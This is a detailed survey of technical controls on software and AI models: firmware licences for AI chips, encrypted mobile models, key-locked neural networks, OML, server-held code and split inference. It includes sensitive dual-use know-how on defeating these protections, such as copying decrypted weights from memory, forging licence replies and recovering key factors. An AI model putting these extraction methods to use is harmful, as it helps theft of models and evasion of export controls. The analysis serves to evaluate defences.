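*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version of such a licence that a manufacturer could add by changing only the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. It would therefore also work on some chips that customers already own. The design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use.

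Each licence contains the number of cycles it allows, the identity of one chip and a licence number, with the regulator's signature over all of them. The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts, it looks for a licence in its own memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature is the regulator's.
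3. If no licence passes, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If a licence passes, it first records the licence number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. It counts the meter down as it works. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in 5.8 days. Any unused cycles are lost when the chip loses power, so owners would have a reason to keep their chips running.

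The chip never has to contact a server. Its owner can collect the identity numbers of all the chips in a data centre, email them to the regulator and load the licences that come back. This works even for chips deliberately cut off from every network. The chip still depends on the issuer, but the messages can travel by any route and arrive well before the chip needs them.

The design depends on three hardware features, including firmware verification and rollback protection. Firmware verification makes the chip reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. Without it, an owner could load firmware that omits the licensing. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling genuine older firmware that predates the requirement, a gap that 2K's update left open. This protection works only on chips that have installed the new firmware and raised their minimum permitted version.

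The third feature is memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. The chip needs this memory to record which licences it has used. If the owner could restore an earlier state of the memory, the chip would accept a used licence again, much as a program accepts an expired token when someone turns its clock back.

Petrie infers from NVIDIA's published description of its H100, a widely used AI chip, that it has all three. He estimates that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that existing chips could support the scheme within a year. These are an outsider's rough guesses, since manufacturers do not publish the details needed to confirm them.

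### How large a licence should be

Choosing the size of a use-limited licence raises the same problem as choosing the lifetime of a date-limited token. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company owns 100,000 chips and each has a fresh licence for 10²¹ operations, the chips can together perform 10²⁶ operations after the regulator stops issuing licences. That is enough for a training run at the order's reporting threshold, even though each licence seems modest for one chip.

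To limit the remainder to 1% of that amount, each licence would have to allow only 10¹⁹ operations, which a chip at full speed would perform in under three hours. Petrie's design may not be able to record so many licences. He suggests recording them in tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has a hundred fuses and each licence uses one, each licence must cover about 18 days of a five-year working life.

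Petrie offers another method for chips without suitable memory. The chip includes a nonce in each authorisation request, so it does not need to keep a permanent record of old licences, and the allowances could be small. But an owner who needed a new authorisation every few hours would have to have a reliable connection to the regulator, and would lose the main convenience of offline licensing.

An owner who stockpiles licences can run a chip for longer after a revocation. A chip with five unused licences, for example, can keep running until all five are used up. The regulator could refuse to grant more licences until the chip provides evidence that it has used its earlier ones. An end date on each licence would also help, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not change.

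### Attacks on the chip

Petrie admits that firmware alone cannot protect a chip from someone who attacks the hardware. An owner might interfere with the signals the meter counts, run the chip in a way that avoids the meter check, or disable the mechanism that stops the chip. Comparing several meters would make tampering harder. The regulator's private key is another weak point, because anyone who stole it could issue valid licences for any chip. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators.

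A single mistake in the firmware could do more damage than any of these. If the manufacturer signs and releases a flawed version, chips that have not since raised their minimum version can keep running it indefinitely. A software flaw is also easy to exploit across a data centre, whereas an attacker has to repeat a delicate physical attack on each chip. Petrie therefore thinks the scheme should prioritise preventing attacks that are repeatable on thousands of chips at low cost.

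How well this would work depends on whether the owner wants to avoid discovery, a distinction between attackers that O'Gara and colleagues take from earlier research. Surprise inspections could deter a company that wants to keep buying chips, since an inspector might find signs of tampering or notice missing chips. They would do little against a government that has already taken the chips and is willing to spend heavily on breaking their protections. Petrie presents the firmware version as a stopgap until manufacturers can build stronger protection into new chips, which he expected to take two to four years.

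Like the billing meter in Microsoft's containers, a chip's meter measures how much its owner computes but not what for.

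## Decryption keys released by a server

A provider can stop customers from loading a model with a different program by encrypting the weights and keeping the key on a server. A customer who skips the licence check then has only an unreadable file. The exchange has five steps:

1. The provider chooses a random key, encrypts the weights with it and ships the encrypted file.
2. The client contacts the server and shows that it has a licence.
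3. The server checks the licence and, if it is valid, sends the key over a secure connection.
4. The client uses the key to decrypt the weights into the machine's memory.
5. The processor reads the weights from memory and runs the model.

The protection is very strong until the server sends the key. A standard 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess. Altering the client doesn't help because the client doesn't contain the key, and a server emulator can't supply the key unless somebody has already obtained it.

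An ordinary processor can only run a model with decrypted weights, so the client has to decrypt them before use. The weights and the key are then both on a machine that the user controls. An attacker who can read the program's memory can copy the weights, or keep the key and decrypt the file again later. The server can refuse to send the key next time, but this only stops customers who saved neither the key nor the decrypted weights.

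Providers can reduce the exposure a little. A client could decrypt one layer of the network at a time and erase it after use, so the whole model is never in memory at once, but every layer still passes through memory in a single run. A provider could also encrypt each customer's file with a different key. One customer's key would not open another's file, but the decrypted weights would be the same for everyone.

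Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid the problem. But Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, say it takes several orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary inference. A more practical option is to release the key only to hardware that can prove it will hide the weights from the machine's owner.

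### Apple's Core ML

Since 2020, Apple has offered key release to app developers through Core ML, the framework that apps on iPhones, Macs and other Apple devices use to run AI models. The developer generates a key with Apple's programming tools and encrypts the model with it, and Apple keeps a copy of the key on its servers. According to Apple's developer documentation, the device fetches the key the first time an app loads the model, which requires an internet connection. The device then stores the key so the app can load the model offline.

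Storing the key after the first load lets someone use an app offline, such as on a plane, but it leaves the developer little control from then on. The stored key works like a licence token that never expires.

Apple's operating system handles the key for the app and decrypts the model only in memory. iPhone owners normally can't read an app's memory because Apple restricts what software the phone will run. After the model first loads, the secrecy of its weights depends on those restrictions and no longer on the server.

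### Encrypted models in Android apps

The best evidence on how encryption has worked in practice is six years old. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. Of these, 41% shipped their models unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy the model.

The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from memory on their own phones. They selected 82 apps but got the AI feature to run in only 29, partly because many of the Chinese apps were for banking or loans and required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, not the 66% given in the paper.

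That figure is rough. The researchers chose many of the apps for their popularity, and nobody knows how the 53 apps they could not test would have fared. But they deliberately used a simple attack and spent no more than about two hours on each app, so a more determined attacker would probably have done better.

Most of the recovered models were easy to find because the apps left them decrypted in memory until the phone reclaimed the space. Extra encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted its models individually and then encrypted the bundle containing them, and another app also encrypted the code that ran the model. Sun and colleagues recovered both apps' models, because each app had to undo all of its encryption before using them.

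The researchers also found a weakness in how software checked authorisation. Many developers bought their models from specialist companies, whose software checked a licence file before decrypting the model. Developers usually shipped that file inside the app without protection, so anyone could copy it. In 60 cases, apps from different companies used the same licence, and 12 companies shared a single licence. Some of this sharing may have been legitimate, but the researchers suspected that much of it was not.

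Face++, one of the model sellers, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. For $10,000, a developer could instead authorise up to 10,000 devices, but each had to contact Face++ first. The server check let Face++ count devices and charge for them, which it could not do with the offline licence.

Sun and colleagues told 12 major companies what they had found, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

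### The position in 2026

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still count decryption at run time as a central weakness in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on AI models in mobile apps and defences against them. But they also call model stealing "far from trivial" and warn against assuming that every model on a phone is easy to steal. Developers can use their own encryption methods and software for running models, which may make it hard for an attacker to recognise the model in memory or get a complete, usable copy.

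Some newer defences tie a model to a particular app. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which scrambles some of the weights so that only a key derived from the app's digital signature restores them. A model copied into a different app gives poor answers, and the software will not run an altered model. MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.45 seconds to start-up. Like a licence check, though, it relies on code that the phone's owner can change.

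The survey concludes that current defences are partial and have significant drawbacks. It also notes that most research concerns image recognition, and that few people have studied the security of language models and image generators on phones. Those models are much larger than the ones in the 2020 study, which ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, so that study's success rates may not apply to them.

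### The darknet argument

An attacker who has decrypted a model can give it to people who have never contacted the provider's server. Four Microsoft researchers, Biddle, England, Peinado and Willman, made the general form of this argument about music, films and software in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share such files without permission, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks.

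Their argument has three premises:

- If a provider distributes something widely, some of the recipients will be able to get it in a form that they can copy.
- People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link people to one another.

A few skilled users can therefore supply everybody else. A protection system that stops 99.9% of customers from extracting a file still fails if the remaining 0.1% share it. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" concludes that sellers who compete with the darknet must do so on convenience and price, because extra protection only makes the legal version less attractive.

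An attacker may need to break into only a few apps, because many apps can share the same model. In the 2020 study, Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, in 81 apps. The models they recovered from 18 apps were in use in 347 apps.

The argument is weaker when its premises don't hold. A provider that supplies a model to ten hospitals under contract has not distributed it widely, and each hospital has a reputation to protect and few reasons to leak the model. A specialised model may interest few people outside its industry. Sharing also carries legal risks, especially for people who run large file-sharing services.

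Even a large AI model is practical to download. A model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Running it is harder, because few people own suitable hardware.

A leak that reaches 1% of potential customers costs a seller little, but if what leaks is a dangerous AI model, that 1% could include the people the provider most wanted to keep it from.

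### Models that need a secret to work

Some researchers have tried to make a stolen copy of a model useless by building the need for a key into the model's calculations, so that there is no separate check to remove. Three designs show how this can work.

AuthNet, which Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AUTHNET*, designed for image classifiers, uses a secret pattern the size of the input image. For each image, the user computes

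image′ = mask × image + offset

and gives the model the result. The mask and offset are the key, and they are the same for every image. To build the lock, the designers pick some neurons (the network's individual computing units) that are normally almost inactive, and calculate a pattern that makes them respond strongly. They then retrain the later layers on images with the pattern and correct labels, mixed with images that have no pattern and random labels. The network learns to answer properly only when the pattern has activated those neurons.

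*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents EdgePro, which randomly selects about 5% of the neurons in each layer and assigns each a fixed value. During an authorised run, the software overwrites those neurons with their assigned values and multiplies each layer's output by a secret factor. The model is trained to give correct outputs under these conditions and incorrect outputs otherwise.

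KeyObf, the scheme from Song and colleagues, needs no retraining. If a layer computes y = Wx + b, multiplying both W and b by a number α changes its output to αy. A later step has to multiply by 1/α to put this right. KeyObf splits that correction into two factors:

1/α = r_emb × r_key

The model contains r_emb, and the user's key unlocks r_key from a separate file. Suppose α is 0.25, so the signal must be multiplied by 4 to correct it. If r_key is 20, then r_emb is 0.2, because the two multiply to 4. Someone who has the model without the key can multiply only by 0.2, which leaves the signal 20 times too weak. In the tests, each model had ten such points, and the most secure version used a different r_key for each channel of the signal, 352 in all for one network.

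| Design | Average accuracy of the original | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthNet, 6 models | 88.3% | 87.4% | 22.5% |
| EdgePro, 12 models | 79.6% | 78.9% | 6.3% |
| KeyObf, 6 models | 71.39% | 71.38% | Refuses to run; invalid output if the user bypasses the refusal |

The averages for AuthNet and EdgePro come from the individual results in the two papers, whose own summaries give slightly different figures. Readers cannot use this table to rank the designs, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. Legitimate users lose very little accuracy with any of the designs, though KeyObf nearly doubled the average running time, from 209 to 391 milliseconds. Almost all of that increase came from its other disguises, and the key itself added about one millisecond.

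### Attacks on the three designs

The designers mostly tested attackers who had the model but not the key. Cai and colleagues tried retraining AuthNet models, removing neurons from them and training imitations on their answers. An attacker who tried to reconstruct the secret pattern using 100 to 500 images in both plain and patterned form reached 38% to 49% accuracy. Adding random noise to the patterned images reduced that to between 29% and 43%.

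An attacker with labelled training data did better. With a tenth of one network's training set, the attacker built a substitute pattern that gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original model. Cai and colleagues stress this gap, but a model that picks the right one of ten classes 71% of the time is still useful for some purposes.

EdgePro did well against retraining in most tests. Removing 60% of the neurons from a small digit-recognition network raised its accuracy without the key to as much as 62%, but the same attack achieved little on larger networks. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the scaling factors and searches for the secret neurons. When the digit network had one secret neuron and the attacker knew its layer, the search could take as little as 16 seconds, though it found a different neuron that worked nearly as well. With two secret neurons the search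 took over 13 hours, and an attacker who did not know the layers ran out of time.

Song and colleagues tested KeyObf by simulating an attacker who bypasses the refusal and tries up to 2,000 sets of key factors, using 100 labelled images to judge each set. With ten factors, the attack restored at least 90% of the original accuracy in all three trials. With 22 it did so in one of three trials, and with 44 or more it did so in none. Three trials are too few to establish a safe number of factors, and an attacker could make more than 2,000 attempts.

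All three designs would let a legitimate user pass the key on, and none of these tests covers that case. AuthNet's pattern works for every image, so a user who shares it with a friend also gives the friend use of the model. Cai and colleagues assume that another system, such as a protected container, keeps the pattern from attackers, but they do not study that system.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who learns EdgePro's secret values can use the model normally. They also assume an attacker who can read the device's memory at any time. But the secret values must be in memory while the model runs, so this attacker should be able to read them without any search.

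KeyObf gives every user a different key, but each key unlocks the same set of factors. One dishonest user could release those factors and make everyone's copy usable without permission. The designers assume that authorised users won't share their keys. The scheme has no way to revoke a key, and Song and colleagues leave this to future work.

These designs are more useful against a thief who gets only the model file. They also reduce what a provider has to guard from a whole model to a small secret. A server could hold that secret and send it only when needed, but a user who receives it could keep it, as with any decryption key.

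### Permission for every input

A secret that worked for only one input would be much less useful to share. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new way to distribute models based on this idea, also called OML, which is short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Anyone could download an OML model and run it on their own machine, but it would give good answers only with the owner's permission for each input.

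In the ideal version, a user computes a short code h(x) from an input x and sends the code to the owner. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to turn the code into a permission token for that input. The user then runs the model on x and the token. Each token works for only one input, so old tokens don't help a user run the model on new inputs.

The client could not generate these tokens itself or rely on recorded ones, but the user would need a connection to the server for every new input.

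The owner's ability to prevent misuse would depend on what the code h(x) reveals about the input x. If the code hides the input, the user keeps their privacy, but the owner can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The owner can still limit how many requests a user makes or cut the user off. If the code reveals the input, the owner can judge each request, but the user gets little more privacy than they would by sending their data to a hosted model.

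Making the model depend on the token is the harder problem. A user could remove an ordinary signature check, so Cheng and colleagues want to build the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would be as hard as retraining the model. They prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the model, but there is no practical version of that technique.

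They also prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Even an honest answer gives something away, because a user can train a new model on the answers, a process called distillation. Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker can learn a copy with average squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

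N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorised answers. Here d measures how complex the model is, and C is a constant. More complex models take more answers to copy, and halving the permitted error quadruples the number in this formula. An owner who wants to prevent copying therefore has to limit how many answers each customer gets, however good the tokens are.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, is much less ambitious. It uses fingerprinting, which generally means training a model to give distinctive answers to certain secret questions. If the owner suspects that a company is running an unauthorised copy, it can ask those questions and check for the distinctive answers. The model can still run without permission, so the owner relies on catching violators later and making them pay, for example from a deposit. The paper calls this "next-day security".

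Penalties after the event may be adequate for collecting fees from businesses that offer a model to the public, since the owner can query their services like any other customer. But someone who runs a copy privately doesn't have to let the owner query it. By the paper's definitions, such penalties can make a model "monetizable", but a "loyal" model has to block a forbidden use before it happens, which OML 1.0 does not do.

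## Program code kept on the server

Instead of relying on a decryption key, which opens the whole file at once, a provider can ship a program with some of its code missing and keep that code on a server. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* that this is appealing because the attacker controls the device, so the defender can rely only on its own remote servers and the protections inside the program.

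In code mobility, the server sends the missing pieces of the program to the client while the program is running, and the client runs them. In client-server code splitting, the server runs the missing pieces itself, using inputs from the client, and sends back the results.

Suppose a company sells a program that plans delivery rounds, and the valuable part is a function that estimates how long each stop will take. With code mobility, the program downloads that function when it first needs it. With client-server splitting, the program sends the details of each stop to the server, which returns the estimate in minutes.

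If a program downloads a function from the server, the user can record it, because a processor can only run code that is in the machine's memory. Client-server splitting keeps the function on the server, so the user can record only the requests sent to it and the responses.

Those answers may still reveal how the function works. If a stop with one parcel takes five minutes and a stop with three takes nine, a user might guess that the function allows three minutes per stop and two per parcel, and could confirm this with a few more questions. But if the estimate depended on 32 yes-or-no facts in no simple pattern, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations, and a user asking ten questions a second would need over 13 years to try them all. Most useful functions fall between these two cases, since they follow patterns that aren't obvious.

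When a program is split between client and server, the user sees only the inputs and outputs of the code kept on the server. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can provide this protection for every program. Splitting doesn't protect a function that users can work out from its inputs and outputs.

Splitting also requires a trip to the server every time the program uses the missing code. If each trip takes 50 milliseconds, a function called 10,000 times in sequence adds more than eight minutes. A downloaded function needs only one trip, which is a large part of the appeal of code mobility.

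### How a program fetches its missing code

The most developed public version of code mobility came from ASPIRE, a European research project that ran from 2013 to 2016 with three security companies, Nagravision, SafeNet and Gemalto. Cabutto, Falcarin and colleagues, in *Software Protection with Code Mobility*, described the basic design in 2015:

1. The developer marks the functions to remove. A tool cuts them out of the finished program and stores them on the server as numbered blocks.
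2. Wherever the program used to call a removed function, it now looks up the function's address in a table. At first, the table contains the address of a stub, a short piece of code that requests the missing block.
3. The stub passes on the block's number, and the client downloads the block.
4. The client puts the block at an unpredictable place in memory and replaces the stub's address in the table with the block's.
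5. The program carries on in the downloaded block. Later calls find its address in the table and go straight there.

Someone who studies the program file without running it can't see the code kept on the server. *SIP Shaker* (2019), a paper on combining software protections, adds that sending code in pieces limits how much an attacker can get at once, but requires a constant connection.

In the 2015 design, each block stayed in memory until the program closed, so a patient user could collect all the blocks by trying every feature in one session. A player of *Silent Hunter 5* could have collected its missions in much the same way.

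### Replacing the code while the program runs

Abrath and colleagues extended this design so that the server could take blocks back. The server sends the client a command to flush a block, which means deleting it from memory and pointing the table at the stub again. The program then has to download the block again when it next needs it, and the server can send a different version. The client is supposed to confirm each flush. If it doesn't, the server can treat this as a sign of tampering and stop sending blocks.

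Some versions do the same job with different instructions in a different order. This hinders attackers because they usually run a program many times, using small scripts to get back to the code they are studying. A script that relies on the layout of the code may fail when the layout changes.

Other versions change how the program arranges its data. Abrath and colleagues give the example of a shooting game in which a cheat makes the walls transparent. Cheating tools can find the number that controls transparency by following a fixed route through the game's memory. Rearranging only the code leaves that route intact, while rearranging the data breaks it. Every block of code in use then has to use the same data arrangement, so the server keeps track of which versions work together.

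Varying the code makes it harder to study but doesn't stop users from keeping it. If a user saves a complete set of matching blocks from one session, those blocks should keep working together. Abrath and colleagues expect developers to counter this with remote attestation, in which the server requires evidence that the client is running fresh code rather than old copies from disk. In their design, software on the attacker's own machine produces that evidence, so the attacker can try to fake it.

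A better answer is to make the old code useless. A video service can send the client a new decoding function and then encode the next frames so that only that function can read them. Abrath and colleagues report that some live pay-TV systems send new decryption code with the picture, up to several times a second, and that this provides strong protection in practice. Live television loses value quickly, so a pirate has to crack each version within seconds or minutes, and work on tens or hundreds of versions in parallel.

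Pay-TV companies can do this because their customers keep needing something new. A customer who has saved a working set of a program's blocks, and wants nothing more from it, loses nothing when the server switches to a new version.

### Making attacks unprofitable

ASPIRE's designers had the usual aim of making attacks unprofitable rather than impossible, and counted it as a success if attackers moved on to another company's software. They designed ASPIRE only to protect programs that are always online from attackers who want money.

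This protection also has drawbacks for the provider, mainly slower software. Abrath and colleagues measured the slowdown in bzip2, a file compression program. They made different sets of functions downloadable, which accounted for about 20%, 50% or all of the program's running time. In one set of runs, the client fetched each block of code once and kept it. In the others, it discarded its blocks at regular intervals, and the server picked each replacement at random from 600 versions.

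| Share of running time in downloadable functions | Extra time, fetched once | Extra time, refreshed every 5 seconds | Extra time, refreshed every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 14% | 16% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 63% | 74% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 98% | 132% |

The program took 279 seconds without protection. With everything downloadable and refreshed every second, it took 647 seconds and fetched nearly 10,000 blocks. Most of the slowdown came from refreshing at all, rather than from how often it happened. With 20% downloadable, refreshing five times as often raised the overhead only from 14% to 16%.

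Abrath and colleagues stress that these overheads are not realistic, because nobody would protect a compression program this way and they deliberately chose functions that run constantly. A function that runs only when a film starts needs to be downloaded at most once per film, however often the server flushes it. They noticed only slight delays in the companies' own test software, a video player and a licence manager, but did not time them.

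Block size also matters. In another test, the client repeatedly downloaded a decryption routine of about 1.14 megabytes with a key hidden inside it. Refreshing it every second made the program take 14.2% longer and used 205 megabytes of data in about three minutes. Refreshing it every five seconds cut the slowdown to 2.0% and the data use to 37 megabytes.

In the bzip2 test, the server used 0.1% to 0.2% as much processor time as the client, so one server processor could in principle serve 500 to 1,000 such clients. A server that runs the missing code itself has to do that computation for every customer.

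Some providers can't use code mobility at all. Abrath and colleagues note that Apple's iOS has the necessary technical features, but that app-store rules requiring all code to be in the original download could prevent its use.

### How professional attackers work

Professional testers spent several months attacking ASPIRE's protections on the companies' software, but only in the versions without renewal. The renewable versions were not ready because the project had scheduled the testing alongside the final research. Abrath and colleagues later compared the renewable versions with the testers' steps and concluded that renewal would have hindered those steps, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from giving details. The evidence that renewal slows down a skilled attacker is therefore mostly the designers' own judgement.

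The tests are more informative about the attackers. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017) studied the testers' three reports in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*. One team had to break the copy protection of a media player, another to forge a licence key, and the third to log in to a password system without valid credentials. Seven researchers annotated the reports separately, making 459 notes in total, and then met to agree on what the attackers had done.

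The attackers kept estimating how much work each approach would take and chose the easiest. They rarely tried to undo a protection, for example by turning scrambled code back into readable code, because this was usually difficult and took a lot of work. They preferred to leave the protection in place and change what the program did while it ran. For example, they might intercept a call to a protective function, skip the function and return a false answer. When nothing simpler worked, they wrote replacement code.

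They also ran pieces of a program in isolation by writing a small program that loaded one protected function and fed it inputs. This should work on a block that the server has sent to the client, but it can't work on a function that never leaves the server.

An attacker can defeat client-server splitting by forging the server's replies if the server returns only a verdict, as in a licence check. If the server returns the driving time between two addresses, the attacker has to know the correct time, or at least a plausible one.

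Three reports are a small sample, and Ceccato and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply generally. The testers gave no figures for how long each activity took, so the study can't show how much any protection delayed them. But Van den Broeck, Coppens and De Sutter (2019) describe a related pattern in *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections*. Professional and amateur attackers who had found a small part of a protection inside a program could too easily work outwards to its most vulnerable points. The stubs and download code in a program with missing pieces could give an attacker this kind of starting point.

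Ceccato and colleagues recommend protections that an attacker can get around only by writing a substantial amount of new code. A server that does essential work should meet that standard, but it is easy to overestimate how essential the work is.

### What the *SimCity* servers did

In March 2013, Electronic Arts (EA) released *SimCity*, a city-building game from its studio Maxis that required an internet connection even for solo play. Server failures locked many buyers out at launch, and players asked why the game needed the servers.

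Maxis answered that the servers did part of the computing. PC Gamer's *Maxis explains the use of SimCity always-online DRM* quoted a statement to this effect from Lucy Bradshaw, who ran the studio. She also said in an interview that Maxis had moved "a significant amount of the calculations" to its servers. According to GamesRadar's *SimCity owners getting the offline mode they (thought they) want(ed)*, the game's official Twitter account told players that Maxis simulated the entire region (a group of neighbouring cities that can trade and share services) on the server, so offline play was "just not possible".

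Tests soon cast doubt on this. Kotaku played the standard game for 19 minutes without a connection, though the city could not communicate with others in its region. GameSpot's *SimCity servers aren't required, offline mode possible* reported an anonymous source's claim that the servers stored saved games and handled similar tasks but did nothing for the game itself.

A modder called Azzer then tried to infer the servers' role from the data they sent and received. In MCV's *Bradshaw’s "straight answers" challenged by SimCity modder*, Azzer reported that the servers sent only a few plain numbers about each city, such as its spare power or number of spare fire engines, and that a player's own computer could do all their calculations, even for a whole region. Azzer thought Maxis could add an offline mode with a simple switch that made the game read these numbers from local memory.

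On 15 March, Bradshaw published a more precise account in *SimCity Update* (Bradshaw, 2013). She wrote that the servers updated the state of each region, ran a global market whose prices followed supply and demand, passed gifts between players, stored saved cities and checked that they were legitimate. None of these tasks involved simulating the inside of a single city. She also conceded that Maxis could have built a limited offline mode but rejected the idea because it did not fit the studio's vision for the game.

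### The work of replacing them

Maxis changed its mind and started work on an offline mode that August. Simon Fox, the engineer who led the work, wrote in *Engineering SimCity for Offline Play* (Fox, 2014) that it would take more than six and a half months in total. His team moved the regional simulation from the server to the player's computer, rewriting its Java code in another programming language, C++. They also had to rework how the game saved and loaded cities, adjust trading between cities, and make everything run well on slower computers.

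Fox acknowledged that someone had removed the game's "time check" soon after launch, which let people keep playing offline. But he wrote that those players couldn't save their progress or connect to other cities, including ones they had made. The offline mode came out in March 2014, about a year after the game. It let one player run several cities in a region and save them on their own computer, according to PC Gamer's *SimCity offline mode arrives today*.

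Azzer was right that an ordinary computer could do the servers' work, since Maxis eventually had ordinary computers do it. But a calculation that takes a millisecond can depend on rules that take months to program and adjust, and Fox specifically denied that his team could just flip a switch.

Six and a half months is only a rough guide to how long an outsider would have needed. Fox was defending a company that had insisted the job was difficult, and he did not say how many people worked on it. His team also had to meet a commercial standard and avoid damaging the multiplayer game, while a pirate could have made do with a cruder version. But Maxis had the server's original code, whereas an outsider would have had to work out the server's rules from the traffic, as Azzer had begun to do.

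The game designer Raph Koster wrote in *Requiring online for single-player* that imitating a game server after its owner has shut it down can be laborious, because it means working out "every rule and bug". The work is easier while the server is running, because people can send it requests and compare its responses with their own version's.

### When keeping code on a server works

Players needed *SimCity*'s servers to play a region or save a city, but not to build one city for an evening. A provider therefore has to consider whether the program is still worth having without the code kept on the server. Moving only a rarely used feature to the server protects that feature but not the rest of the program, so the server has to hold code that is necessary for whatever the provider most wants to control.

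The function kept on the server also has to be hard to infer. Customers can work out a function through ordinary use if it returns a few plain numbers by a simple rule, and a yes-or-no answer is easy to forge. Functions with many inputs and complicated rules are better candidates, as are functions whose answers depend on information only the server has, such as what other customers are doing. Limiting how many answers each customer gets also helps, as it does with an OML model.

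Finally, the missing part must take a lot of work to rebuild, even for someone who understands roughly what it does. The provider should compare that work with the replacement's total value to all potential users, because one person can write it and everyone else can copy it.

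## Model weights divided between device and server

Developers can keep some of an AI model's weights on a server, much as they can keep a program's code there. In hybrid inference, the user's device holds most of the weights and does most of the arithmetic, the server holds the rest of the weights, and every answer requires both the device and the server.

The simplest division is by layers. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, so a provider could ship most of them and run the rest on its server. But the device would send the inputs to the server's layers and receive their outputs, and its owner could use both to train replacements for those layers. A stronger design also has to hide how the server's part transforms its inputs.

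In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Microsoft, proposed dividing a model's weights between a device and a server. Running models in the cloud is expensive, and they wanted to move the work onto cheaper machines without letting the owners of those machines steal the model. They assume an attacker who fully controls the device and knows the model's architecture and the whole protocol, but who can reach the server only by sending it queries.

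### Taking out the strongest components

Most of a layer's weights form a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. The layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by this matrix. Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component detects one pattern, v, in the input and adds one pattern, u, to the output. The number σ is the component's strength, and the sum starts with the strongest component. In several popular language models, Refael and colleagues found that strength falls very quickly from one component to the next in important layers, so a few components may account for much of a layer's output.

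SLIP keeps the k strongest components of selected matrices on the server and puts the sum of the others on the device. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. Each component takes 4,096 numbers for its input pattern and 4,096 for its output pattern, with the strength multiplied into one of them. The 64 strongest components therefore take 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the original. The device stores its part as an ordinary full-sized matrix, so it does as much multiplication as it would with the whole layer.

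Refael and colleagues define three measures of a good split:

- **Parameter density** is the server's share of the model's weights. A lower figure means less work for the server.
- **Usefulness** compares the original model's average error with the error of a model that an attacker rebuilds from the device's part. If the original's error is 2 and the best rebuilt model's is 8, the ratio is 0.25, and the split's usefulness is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A higher figure is better for the provider.
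- **Safety** means that having the device's part doesn't help an attacker who can already query the complete model. Any copy they can make with it, they could have made about as well from queries alone.

Safety is the hardest property to establish. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has a safe split, and they support this with experiments.

They do prove that withholding only one component is not enough. The patterns in a singular value decomposition are at right angles to one another, so someone who has all but one can work out the direction of the last, just as two edges of a box at one corner fix the direction of the third.

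Larger splits have the same weakness. If the server keeps 64 components of the example matrix, the device's part still reveals the 64-dimensional spaces that contain the missing input and output patterns. Only the connection between the two spaces stays secret. With a clean split at full precision, an attacker therefore has to find only 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, rather than the 524,288 that the server stores. The attacker might have more to find if the weights are rounded, which could blur the two spaces, or if the provider chooses a less clean split.

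### Masking the server's results

Suppose the server sent the device a layer's input, received the device's share of the result, added its own share and sent back the total. After about 4,096 different inputs, the device's owner could have enough equations to solve for every weight in the example matrix. SLIP prevents this with random masks. Writing W_D for the device's part of the matrix and W_S for the server's, the exchange for one layer has five steps:

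1. In advance, the server picks a random mask r, calculates W_D r and stores both.
2. When the layer's input a arrives, the server sends the device a + r.
3. The device returns W_D(a + r).
4. The server subtracts W_D r, which leaves W_D a.
5. The server adds its own share, W_S a, and applies the layer's remaining step, a simple non-linear function. The result is the input to the next layer.

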